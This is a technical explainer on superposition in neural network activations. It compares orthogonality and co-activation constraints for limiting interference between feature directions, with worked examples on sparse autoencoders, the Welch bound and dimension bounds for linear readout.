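# Limiting interference between feature directions: orthogonality and co-activation

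## Feature directions, superposition and interference

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer represents the input as a list of numbers called the activation vector. In a language model, this vector often has a few thousand entries for each token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute, describe these vectors in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "the text is in French" or "the text mentions a dog". Most work in the field assumes that each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors. Networks appear to represent far more features than that space has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. A measurement of one feature then picks up part of the others, which is called interference.

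Two constraints could keep interference between features small. The orthogonality constraint requires every pair of feature directions to be perpendicular, or nearly so. The co-activation constraint lets two directions overlap as long as no input activates both features strongly.

### The linear model of activations

Let dᵢ be the direction of feature i, a vector of length one, and let zᵢ be the activation of that feature on the current input. The activation is zero when the property is absent and grows with how strongly it is present. The linear model takes the activation vector x to be a weighted sum:

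x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The directions stay fixed from one input to the next, and only the activations change. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) drew on earlier work to argue for this picture. Their evidence includes a well-known result on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if "royalty" and "gender" were directions that one can add and remove. They also argue that representing features as directions suits the way networks compute, because a neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs and so can pick out such a feature in a single step.

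That weighted sum is an inner product, and it is the standard way to read a feature. To read feature i, take the inner product of x with dᵢ:

dᵢ · x = z₁(dᵢ · d₁) + z₂(dᵢ · d₂) + z₃(dᵢ · d₃) + …

The term for feature i itself is just zᵢ, because a vector of length one has an inner product of 1 with itself. In every other term, the inner product of two unit vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. This is their cosine similarity, cos(i, j): 0 for orthogonal directions, 1 for identical ones, −1 for opposite ones. So

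reading of feature i = zᵢ + Σ cos(i, j) zⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The sum on the right is the interference. Suppose two features have cosine similarity 0.2 and activations 3 and 2. The reading for feature 1 is 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.4, and the reading for feature 2 is 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6. If feature 2 is absent, the reading for feature 1 is correct at 3, but the reading for feature 2 is 0.6 when it should be 0. A negative cosine similarity lowers the readings instead of raising them.

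Some papers define interference by the feature directions alone, often citing *Toy Models of Superposition*. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), for instance, follows it in counting any two directions with a nonzero inner product as interfering. In the formula above, interference requires both a nonzero cosine and an active second feature.

When many features are active at once, their contributions to interference add up. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if at most k features are active, each with an activation of at most 1, the interference on any reading cannot exceed k times the coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the set. With 100 active features and a coherence of 0.05, the bound is 5, five times the largest activation a feature can have. Real errors should usually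 be much smaller because positive and negative contributions partly cancel, but small cosine similarities alone do not guarantee small errors when many features are active.

A reader who knows all the directions can do better than this. In the example, the two readings give two equations in two unknowns, so one can solve for feature 1's true value: (3.4 − 0.2 × 2.6) / (1 − 0.2²) = 3. This is equivalent to reading feature 1 along a direction orthogonal to d₂. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) generalize this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. The direction that reads a feature has to be nearly orthogonal to the directions that write the other features into the sum, but the writing directions can overlap heavily with one another. They therefore split the linear hypothesis into two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first, that activations are weighted sums of directions,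 can be true even when the second, that a single inner product recovers each feature from the sum, is false.

### Superposition and sparsity

The correction works only while there are no more features than dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds at most n mutually orthogonal directions, because such directions are linearly independent. In a plane, for example, two directions can be orthogonal, but a third cannot be orthogonal to both. Once features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, and the only choice is how to distribute the overlap. A better readout does not remove the problem, because recovering three features from a plane means estimating three unknowns from two numbers. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that even the best linear readout leaves a total squared error of at least one feature's variance for every feature beyond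 the number of dimensions.

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap and can interfere. Most features are seldom active. For example, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King (Elhage and colleagues). If features are this sparse, two overlapping features will seldom be active together, and a nonlinear step can remove much of the remaining interference.

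Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 (on) with probability p and 0 (off) otherwise. The two directions are opposites, so their cosine similarity is −1, the largest possible overlap in magnitude, and the activation is the single number x = z₁ − z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the feature values. Many networks use the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying it to x gives the reading of feature 1, and applying it to −x gives the reading of feature 2. The readings are exact unless both features are on, in which case x = 0 and both seem absent.

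That happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs if p is 0.01. The total expected squared error is then 2p² = 0.0002. Storing one feature perfectly and dropping the other would give an expected error of p = 0.01, fifty times as much. The nonlinear step is essential because the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

How far large language models work this way is less certain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, analysed four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them, with squared overlaps inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as their theory predicts. Shi and colleagues point out that this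 analysis treats individual tokens as the features and covers only the output end of the network, so it is weaker evidence about the layers in between. Some features may also need more than one direction. Representations of weekdays and months, for example, form circles in two-dimensional subspaces, although correlated features with one direction each can also produce circles when a layer compresses them.

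### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers can inspect every feature direction in a toy model, but in a trained language model they have to estimate both the features and their directions. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to reconstruct the language model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Most of the evidence on the two constraints comes from SAEs.

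In its simplest form an SAE does three things to an activation vector x:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number for each latent. A latent is one learned unit of the SAE, and its number is essentially an inner-product reading of the kind described above.
2. A sparsifying step sets most of these numbers to zero. In one common version, JumpReLU, each latent has its own learned threshold. A number above the threshold passes through unchanged and any other becomes zero.
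3. The decoder multiplies each surviving activation by that latent's decoder direction and adds the results, plus a constant vector. The output x̂ is the reconstruction.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss such as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents).

The first part is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and its reconstruction. The second part adds a penalty λ for each active latent. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the activations instead of the number of active latents. An SAE's L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

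Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have many latents, but the average number active on a token, called the L0, is small. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, with a target L0 of 80 or 160. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 of these latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

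Researchers treat the decoder directions as estimates of the feature directions dᵢ, and the latent activations as estimates of zᵢ. There are some reasons to doubt these estimates. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Researchers also choose the dictionary's width in advance, so it does not measure how many features the model has. Finally, an SAE decomposes every vector, whether or not the linear model holds for it.

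The thresholds in the sparsifying step can remove false signals from absent features, but they do not correct the distortion between features that are active together. In the earlier example with two features at cosine 0.2, assume that the encoder reads along the same directions as the decoder writes and that both thresholds are 1. When feature 2 is absent, its reading of 0.6 falls below the threshold and correctly becomes zero. When both features are present, their readings of 3.4 and 2.6 pass through with their errors unchanged.

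### The two constraints

Fix a small tolerance ε for overlap, and a level τ above which an activation counts as large.

**Orthogonality constraint:** |cos(i, j)| ≤ ε for every pair of different features i and j.

**Co-activation constraint:** |cos(i, j)| may exceed ε only if no input has both zᵢ > τ and zⱼ > τ.

The orthogonality constraint requires directions to be exactly orthogonal when ε = 0 and allows them to be nearly orthogonal when ε is small and positive. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) includes the second version in its definition of the linear representation hypothesis and calls it quasi-orthogonality. Any set of directions that satisfies the orthogonality constraint also satisfies the more permissive co-activation constraint, because no pair exceeds ε.

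What it permits is easiest to see in numbers. The table gives the plain inner-product readings for two features at several degrees of overlap.

| cos(1, 2) | True activations | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 and 2 | 3.4 and 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 3 and 2 | 4.8 and 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 2.7 |
| −1 | 3 and 2 | 1 and −1 |
| −1 | 3 and 0 | 3 and −3 |

The co-activation constraint forbids the third and fifth rows (for any τ below 2) and allows the fourth and sixth. In the allowed rows the active feature reads correctly. More generally, under the constraint a heavily overlapping partner can shift the reading of a strongly active feature by at most τ. The constraint doesn't limit the error in the partner's own reading to τ, as in the fourth row, where an absent feature reads 2.7. It is therefore useful only to a reader that can reject that false signal.

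A ReLU is enough for opposite directions because it turns −3 into zero. For directions that nearly coincide, a threshold of 1 fails, and reading the features correctly requires some form of competition between them. *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes an SAE whose encoder selects the latent with the largest reading, subtracts that latent's contribution from the vector, and repeats this on the remainder. In the fourth row, it selects feature 1 and subtracts 3d₁, which leaves nothing, so feature 2 correctly stays at zero. In the third row, where the true activations are 3 and 2, it first assigns 4.8 to feature 1, which leaves feature 2 with a reading of only 4.7 − 0.9 × 4.8 = 0.38. A dictionary for such an encoder can therefore contain closely aligned directions, provided that they do not co-activate.

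The orthogonality constraint depends only on the feature directions, so anyone with an SAE's decoder matrix can check it by computing every cosine, without running the model on any text. Checking the co-activation constraint also requires data. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) observe that most existing measures of interference use only the geometry, and so give an overlap the same weight whether the two features fire together constantly or never. Costa and Tolooshams call a large cosine between features that almost never co-activate an "unrealized overlap".

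Whether overlapping feature directions interfere depends on the inputs. The features "the text is in French" and "the text is in German" might share nearly the same direction without harm in a collection of single-language articles. But a bilingual contract could activate both strongly, and the pair would then violate the co-activation constraint even though their directions had not changed.

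## How many directions fit when they must be orthogonal or nearly so

The orthogonality constraint depends only on the feature directions, so geometry alone determines how many features it permits. When the tolerance ε is zero, the number of features m cannot exceed the number of dimensions d.

A large space can fit one more direction than it has dimensions with very little overlap. The lines from the center of a regular simplex (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in three dimensions) to its corners give d + 1 directions, with a cosine similarity of −1/d between every pair. That is −1/2 in the plane, a serious overlap, but only −0.0004 in 2,304 dimensions. Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, has activation vectors of this width, and Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked with an SAE of 65,536 latents on it. A realistic test case is therefore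 65,536 directions in a space that fits only 2,304 orthogonal ones.

### Random directions are nearly orthogonal

The easiest way to find many nearly orthogonal directions is to choose them at random. Garg and colleagues give the standard argument, in which each coordinate of a vector is independently +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so the vector has length one. The cosine similarity of two such vectors is the average of d independent values, each +1 or −1. It has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 1/48, or about 0.021, in 2,304 dimensions.

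Large deviations from zero are extremely rare. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent variables, the cosine of a given pair exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2). A set of m vectors has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs over the tolerance is below m² exp(−dε²/2). If this number is at most 1, some outcome of the coin tosses has no such pair at all. A set of

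m = exp(dε²/4)

directions satisfying the constraint therefore exists. The exponent is proportional to d, so doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions. Elhage and colleagues cited this exponential growth as one reason to find superposition plausible.

For d = 2,304 the formula gives:

| Tolerance ε | Directions guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 317 |
| 0.15 | about 425,000 |
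| 0.20 | about 10 billion |
| 0.30 | about 3 × 10²² |

The first row offers no advantage, since the space can hold 2,304 exactly orthogonal directions. Choosing directions at random fits more than that only when the tolerance is several times larger than 1/√d. Above that level, small increases in tolerance make room for enormous numbers of additional directions.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the angles between directions drawn uniformly from the sphere are approximately normally distributed around 90 degrees when d is large. The cosines are then also approximately normal, with standard deviation 1/√d, so we can estimate how near a feature's closest neighbour should be by chance. Each of the 65,536 directions has 65,535 possible neighbours. A normal variable exceeds 4.2 standard deviations about once in 75,000 draws, so the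 largest of 65,535 cosines should be slightly above 4.2 standard deviations. The standard deviation here is 1/48, which gives a cosine of about 0.09.

That figure is a useful baseline for trained dictionaries. If a latent and its nearest neighbour have a cosine of 0.09, they are no closer than expected by chance. A cosine of 0.5 would be 24 standard deviations out and would need another explanation.

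The coherence of the whole set is larger because it is the maximum over all 2.1 billion pairs. Cai and colleagues also derived the limiting distribution of the smallest angle in a random set, which implies a coherence of about 0.13 for these values.

### The Welch bound

Careful placement can do better than chance, but only up to a point. The Welch bound gives a minimum coherence for any m unit vectors in d dimensions, where m is larger than d:

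coherence ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

The proof uses the m-by-m matrix of cosines between the vectors, which has ones on the diagonal because each vector has a cosine of 1 with itself. The vectors have only d coordinates, so this matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal, which is m. For a fixed sum, the sum of squares is smallest when the values are all equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least d × (m/d)² = m²/d.

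The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squared entries in the matrix. Removing the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m²/d − m for the squared cosines between different vectors. There are m(m − 1) of these squared cosines, so their average is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). The largest is at least the average, and taking the square root gives the bound.

With d = 2,304 and m = 65,536, the bound is √(63,232 / (2,304 × 65,535)), or about 0.020. It changes little with the number of features. It is already 0.015 with twice as many features as dimensions, and it never exceeds 1/√d, about 0.021, however many features there are. For very large m, the bound is therefore far below the lowest coherence that can be achieved.

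Even where the bound is informative, an arrangement that reaches it may not exist. Strohmer and Heath, in *Grassmannian Frames with Applications to Coding and Communication*, show that reaching it requires every pair of directions to have the same absolute cosine and the set to cover all dimensions evenly. With real numbers, this is possible only if m is at most d(d + 1)/2. For d = 2,304 that limit is about 2.66 million, well above 65,536, but staying within the limit does not guarantee that such an arrangement exists. For example, five directions in three dimensions are within the limit, but the lowest coherence they can achieve is 1/√5, or 0.45, which is above the bound of 1/√6, or 0.41.

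In the test case, a random set has a coherence of 0.13, more than six times the Welch bound of 0.020. Its root-mean-square cosine is almost optimal, at 0.0208, since the proof above shows that no arrangement can get below 0.0205. Careful placement can therefore substantially reduce only the largest cosines.

Random directions are as close to the average form of the bound as the feature directions in trained networks, so this closeness is not evidence that training finds efficient arrangements. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, point out that researchers have treated it as such evidence. Two copies of the same orthonormal basis meet the average bound exactly, even though every feature shares its direction with another and no reader could tell the two apart. Only a limit on the maximum overlap, the coherence, excludes such pairs.

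Borobia and colleagues then measured 40 released matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders and the rest from the feed-forward layers of one language model. For each matrix, they computed the average squared interference under the best linear readout. All 40 had more interference than random directions of the same number and dimension. Their interference was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum, while that of the random sets was within 0.05% of it.

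The excess seems to come from the language model rather than from the fitting of SAEs. When the same SAE training recipe was applied to a randomly weighted copy of one small model, the excess fell to between 0.4% and 0.7% in all ten layers. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the measure includes latents that never fire, but it suggests that features learned from text spread out less evenly than random directions would.

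### Interference with 70 active features

Interference adds up over active features, so even a coherence of 0.020 can matter. Suppose that 70 features are active at strength 1 and that the 65,536 directions meet the Welch bound exactly, so that the cosine between any two of them is either +0.0205 or −0.0205.

In the worst case, all the contributions to a reading have the same sign. The reading for an absent feature is then 70 × 0.0205 = 1.43 instead of 0, and the reading for an active feature, which should be 1, can be off by 69 × 0.0205 = 1.41. Both errors are larger than the signal, so no threshold can separate active features from absent ones.

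The signs are usually mixed. If each contribution is equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum typically grows with the square root of their number, as in a random walk. The typical interference is then √70 × 0.0205 = 0.17, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies a given feature correctly more than 99% of the time.

That accuracy still produces many false positives across a whole dictionary. An absent feature's reading has to be off by 2.9 standard deviations to cross the threshold of 0.5, which happens about 1 time in 570 under a normal approximation. With more than 65,000 absent features, about 115 would appear active, more than the 70 that are. Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves one or two false positives but misses about three of the active features. The larger the dictionary, the smaller interference has to be, relative to the gap between present and absent features, to recover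 the whole set of active features.

Random directions give the same typical value, √70/48 = 0.17, but a much larger worst-case value. In a random set of 65,536 directions, the 70 largest cosines with any given feature average about 3.4 standard deviations, or 0.07. If exactly those 70 features are active and the given feature is absent, its readout is about 4.9. Such harmful combinations always exist, and the number of dimensions a network needs depends heavily on whether it has to handle them.

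### Reading every combination of k features

Garg and colleagues work out that number for the strictest case. At most k features are active at once, with activations between −1 and 1. One fixed set of directions must work for every combination of k features, with no reading off by more than a chosen error η (the paper calls it ε, which here already stands for the tolerated overlap). Each reading must be a single inner product, though the direction that reads a feature may differ from the one that represents it.

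They prove two bounds on the number of dimensions, which nearly match:

- About k² log m dimensions are enough.
- At least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions are necessary.

Both leave out constant factors that depend on η. For a fixed number k of simultaneously active features, the total number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so linear reading is compatible with a great deal of superposition. However, doubling k requires roughly four times as many dimensions.

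Far fewer dimensions are needed if the features don't have to be read linearly. A classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, is that about k log(m/k) dimensions suffice for exact recovery when k of the m features are active. The method picks, from all the lists of feature activations that would produce the observed vector, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This is non-linear because the value it assigns to one feature depends on which others could account for the same vector. Identifying the k active features also takes roughly k log(m/k) in information, so the method wastes few dimensions.

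**Why k² log m dimensions are enough.** If each feature is read along the same direction that represents it, and the cosine between any two different directions is below η/k in absolute value, then at most k active features disturb any reading, each by less than η/k. The total disturbance is therefore below η. This bound on the cosines is the orthogonality constraint with ε = η/k. Substituting this ε into the formula for random directions shows that 4(k/η)² ln m dimensions suffice.

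**Why nearly as many are necessary.** A first idea would be to show that a small space must contain many overlapping directions. This fails, since reading and representing directions may differ and overlap between representing directions is then harmless. Garg and colleagues instead study the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the response of the reader for feature i when only feature j is active, at strength 1. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. The proof assumes that d is too small and constructs an input that breaks the error limit:

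1. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon says that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, then any group of m/(4k + 1) features must include a pair in which one feature changes the other's reading by more than η/k.
2. Draw a graph with one point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere this strongly. No group of m/(4k + 1) points is free of lines. Turán's theorem, a classical result on how few lines such a graph can have, then implies that there are many lines in total.
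3. Averaging over the features, at least one reader must respond this strongly to 2k other features.
4. At least k of those 2k responses have the same sign. Activate exactly those k features at strength 1 and leave the reader's own feature off. The reading should be 0, but k contributions of more than η/k add up to more than η.

Alon's theorem also limits how many nearly orthogonal directions can exist, which the Welch bound cannot do for very large m. Applied to the matrix of cosines, it shows that the number of directions with coherence below ε is at most exponential in dε² log(1/ε). Random directions achieve an exponent proportional to dε², so no construction can improve on their exponent by more than a factor of order log(1/ε).

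The lower bound applies only when η is greater than √5 × k^(3/2)/√m, or equivalently when m exceeds 5k³/η². Garg and colleagues consider this a minor restriction because they have in mind a k of around log m, which is 11 for 65,536 features. The restriction matters more for SAEs with more active latents. With k = 70 and m = 65,536, it requires an η above 5.1, five times the largest possible activation. For the theorem to apply at a useful error of 0.5, the dictionary would need about 6.9 million features, or k would have to be 14 or less.

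The sufficient number of dimensions is again of little help. With k = 70 and η = 0.5, the random construction needs about 870,000 dimensions, but 65,536 would give every feature its own orthogonal direction. By the Welch bound, keeping every cosine below 0.5/70, about 0.007, takes at least 15,088 dimensions. A dictionary of 65,536 features in a space of 2,304 dimensions is therefore far from meeting the cosine limit that would protect every combination of 70 features.

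### Reading most combinations

A network may not need protection against every combination of active features to handle ordinary inputs correctly. There are about 10²³⁷ ways to choose 70 features out of 65,536, and text can activate only a minute share of them. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analyses how many dimensions are needed to meet a weaker requirement. The set of active features is fixed first, all the directions are then drawn at random, and it must be likely that every reading is accurate for that set.

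The interference on each reading is now a sum of k random terms, with a standard deviation of at most √(k/d). To keep it small, d has to grow only in proportion to k. A further factor of log m ensures that none of the m readings is an unlucky exception. Without additional noise, Vompa shows that

d ≥ (2k/η²) × ln(2m/p)

dimensions are enough for all readings to be within η of the truth, except with probability p. For k = 70, m = 65,536, η = 0.5 and p = 0.01, this is about 9,200. It is a hundredth of what the random construction needs for all combinations, though still four times the width of Gemma 2 2B.

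The formula is somewhat conservative. In simulations with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features, Vompa found that a normal approximation to the interference closely predicted the failure rate when failures were rare. This approximation never gives a higher failure probability than the bound does, and it occasionally gives a lower one.

| Combinations covered | Reader | Dimensions, up to constants |
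|---|---|---|
| Every set of k features | Non-linear | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Every set of k features | One inner product per feature | k² log m is enough; (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |
| One set, fixed before random directions are drawn | One inner product per feature | k log m is enough |

The saving in the last row depends on the directions being independent of which features occur together. Training breaks this independence because a network learns its directions from the same data that determine which features are active. Training could reduce interference below the random case by choosing directions so that harmful combinations rarely occur on typical inputs. It could also place related features close together, and since related features often occur in the same text, interference would then be worse than the formula predicts. Vompa therefore describes the link between these guarantees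 and real language models as speculative.

### Representation vectors and probe vectors

In Garg and colleagues' terminology, each feature i has a representation vector aᵢ, which it adds to the activations, and a probe vector bᵢ, which is used to read the feature. Accurate linear reading requires bᵢ · aᵢ to be close to 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ to be close to 0 for every other feature j. Neither condition involves the inner product aᵢ · aⱼ, so the lower bound could be proved without considering it.

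Their illustration has two features, "cat" and "happy", in a plane. Suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy", which have a cosine of 0.6. The probes are (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy". Each probe has an inner product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with the other's. If "cat" is active at 3 and "happy" at 2, the activation vector is (4.2, 1.6). The "cat" probe recovers its feature's value exactly, as 4.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 3, and so does the "happy" probe, as 1.25 × 1.6 = 2.

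Representation vectors can overlap far more than this. Proposition 9 of Garg and colleagues says that, with the same k² log m order of dimensions, there is an arrangement in which three apparently disastrous things are true at once and linear reading still works for every combination of k features:

- All the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction.
- All the probe vectors point in nearly the same direction.
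- Each feature's probe vector is nearly orthogonal to its own representation vector.

The construction starts from m + 2 nearly orthogonal unit vectors. Each feature has its own vector cᵢ, and all features share the other two, a* and b*. Each feature's representation and probe vectors are built from these as aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*, with one serving as the representation and the other as the probe. With λ = 3, each representation vector has a squared length of about 10, of which 9 comes from the shared part. Any two representation vectors therefore have a cosine of about 0.9, as do any two probes. A feature's own probe and representation vectors have a cosine of only about 0.1 because they share only cᵢ.

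The probes can read individual features because the shared parts hardly interact. The representation vectors all add a multiple of a*, so that component of the activation vector reflects only the total activation of all features. The probes are nearly orthogonal to a*, so this component barely affects their readings. The remaining interference comes from the inner products of cᵢ with the other features' own vectors, which are nearly orthogonal to it by design. The cosines between representation vectors, 0.9 for every pair, therefore don't show how well the features can be read separately.

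However, longer vectors magnify the small overlaps that remain, so the original set has to be closer to orthogonal. In the proof, this multiplies the sufficient number of dimensions by (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 for λ = 3. Long probes also amplify any noise in the activation vector. Even in the mild "cat" and "happy" example, the probes have length 1.25, so they make random noise 25% larger than probes of length one would.

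Proposition 11 shows that limiting the lengths removes this freedom. Suppose that no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and that every reading is within η of the truth. Then:

- The cosine between a feature's probe and representation vectors is at least (1 − η)/γ².
- The cosine between the representation vectors of two different features is at most ηγ²/(1 − η) + √(1 − (1 − η)²/γ⁴). The same limit applies to two probe vectors.

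When γ = 1 and η is close to zero, the first expression approaches 1 and the second approaches 0. Each feature then has a single direction for both purposes, and different features are nearly orthogonal. But with an error of η = 0.1, the second expression is still 0.55, so the proposition does not rule out considerable overlap between unit vectors that allow fairly accurate reading.

Linear reading is thus accurate if the feature directions are close enough to orthogonal for the number of active features. Near-orthogonality is necessary only if the feature vectors and the vectors that read them must both be short or must be the same. In trained SAEs the encoder and decoder directions usually differ, so a high cosine between two decoder directions does not by itself show that the encoder fails to separate the two latents.

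The Welch bound still applies when features have separate probes. Borobia and colleagues prove that it holds if one replaces the cosines with the inner products bᵢ · aⱼ and scales each probe so that bᵢ · aᵢ = 1. The same rank argument applies to both cases. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, at least one probe must respond to another feature with a strength of at least 0.020, whatever vectors are chosen.

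### Adding a bias and an activation function

Neural networks rarely use an inner product alone. A typical neuron also adds a constant, called a bias, and applies an activation function such as the ReLU. Many features are either present or absent, so recovering their exact strength may be unnecessary. Garg and colleagues ask whether accounting for either fact substantially reduces the number of dimensions needed.

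Their Theorem 12 concerns features that are either 0 or 1, and requires only that each feature's reading be above some threshold when the feature is present and at or below it when the feature is absent. For k below √m, this still takes at least about (k²/log k) × log(m/k) dimensions. The proof is similar to the previous one, with k features that together push an absent feature's reading over its threshold.

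The lower bound for thresholds also applies to neurons with an increasing activation function, because such a function preserves order. If a neuron's output is higher for every input with the feature than for any input without it, the same must be true of the inner product before the bias and activation function are applied. A threshold on the inner product would therefore work equally well.

This includes the ReLU and JumpReLU encoders of ordinary SAEs. The theorem is consistent with the earlier example of two opposite features sharing one dimension, where a ReLU improved the estimated strengths by removing all interference unless both features were active. It describes how the number of dimensions must grow as more features become active together, and a ReLU does little to change that growth.

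To recover features from fewer dimensions than linear recovery needs, a non-linear method has to avoid crediting several features with the same part of the activation vector. For example, the encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* repeatedly selects a latent and subtracts its contribution. Vompa compared this type of encoder with an ordinary one-step encoder on activations from Qwen3-4B, a small language model, allowing 32 active latents in both. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised its prediction loss by 0.100 for the one-step encoder and by 0.041 for repeated selection over 32 steps.

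Repeated processing alone was not enough. A different encoder, which adjusts all the latents together and then keeps the 32 largest, raised the loss by 0.098 after 4 rounds and by 0.132 after 16. On CLIP, a vision model, both methods clearly beat the one-step encoder. Vompa attributes the difference to the language model's activations, in which a few latents are much stronger than the rest. Subtracting the strongest latents first keeps them from distorting the weaker ones.

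Borobia and colleagues estimated where the guarantee fails in the 40 released matrices when features are read using only an inner product and a threshold. For each matrix, they calculated a number of active features at which some combination makes at least one feature unreadable. This number ranged from 13 to 45, and was always 4 to 40 lower than for the same number of random directions in the same dimension. The calculation uses only the decoder directions, so it includes harmful combinations that text may never activate.

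## Overlap between features that are rarely active together

How much the co-activation constraint limits interference depends on whether errors occur because both features are active or because one feature causes a false reading of the other.

### Simultaneous and alternating interference

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simultaneous interference, where both features are active and each distorts the reading of the other, from alternating interference, where only one is active and the overlap makes the other seem active too.

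Suppose two features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs. Both are active on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of inputs, and exactly one is active on 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98%. Alternating interference can therefore occur on about 200 times as many inputs as simultaneous interference, and a ban on co-activation prevents only the simultaneous kind.

Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses the same numbers to explain why opposite directions work well. Such a pair is useful about 2% of the time and fails 0.01% of the time, as long as a ReLU removes the negative false readings.

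Sparsity affects the two kinds of interference differently. If both features become ten times rarer, simultaneous interference becomes a hundred times rarer, but alternating interference becomes only about ten times rarer. The benefit of representing a feature also falls tenfold, because the network uses it less often. Relative to that benefit, simultaneous interference therefore becomes negligible, while alternating interference stays about the same. Gurnee and colleagues infer that simultaneous interference mainly determines whether a network uses superposition. That inference depends on the network being able to remove false readings easily.

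False readings are a bigger problem when features differ in how often they are active. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the expected interference on a feature depends on how often the other features are present. Suppose that a feature active on 0.1% of inputs overlaps with one active on 10%, and that they never co-activate, so the pair satisfies the co-activation constraint. The rare feature still has a false reading on 10% of inputs and a true one on 0.1%, or a hundred false readings for each true one.

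Some measures of interference exclude these errors. For example, the effective interference that Costa and Tolooshams define is zero for any two features that never co-activate, whatever their cosine similarity.

### What a threshold removes and what it costs

A threshold can remove false readings without losing true activations if the false readings are always smaller. Let two directions have a positive cosine similarity c, and let M be the largest activation of feature 1. When feature 1 is active alone, the reading of feature 2 can reach cM. A threshold that removes all these false readings must be at least cM, so it also removes every true activation of feature 2 that is cM or smaller.

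With a cosine of 0.3 and activations of up to 10, the threshold has to be 3. If feature 2's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 10, this threshold removes 30% of them. In general, the share lost equals the cosine under an even spread and is higher if weak activations are more common than strong ones. Negative overlaps don't cause this loss because a threshold of zero is enough. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* accordingly treats positive inner products as the harmful ones.

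The harm from overlap also depends on the type of feature. If features are either off at 0 or on at 1, another such feature produces a false reading of exactly c. Any threshold between c and 1 then separates true readings from false ones, even when c is 0.9. Gurnee and colleagues therefore argue that interference is much worse for features with continuous strengths, since a small true value can look the same as a large value of an overlapping feature.

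Gurnee and colleagues found a likely example of harmless overlap in Pythia, a family of small open language models. The two tokens in "social security" mean something different together than they do separately, so a model benefits from detecting the pair. Such phrases suit superposition because they are either present or absent, and two different phrases of the same length cannot end at the same token. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" but mostly not to either word in other pairs. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, some of them more strongly. However, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination they observed. That sum is an inner-product reading, and applying a threshold to it removes the false readings.

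A feature such as "the text is in French" is harder to share in this way. It may also be either true or false, but a network has to infer it from many small pieces of evidence, so its internal estimate may take any value in between. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond only to French text, which fits this account, though they stress that it is hard to prove a neuron has no other role.

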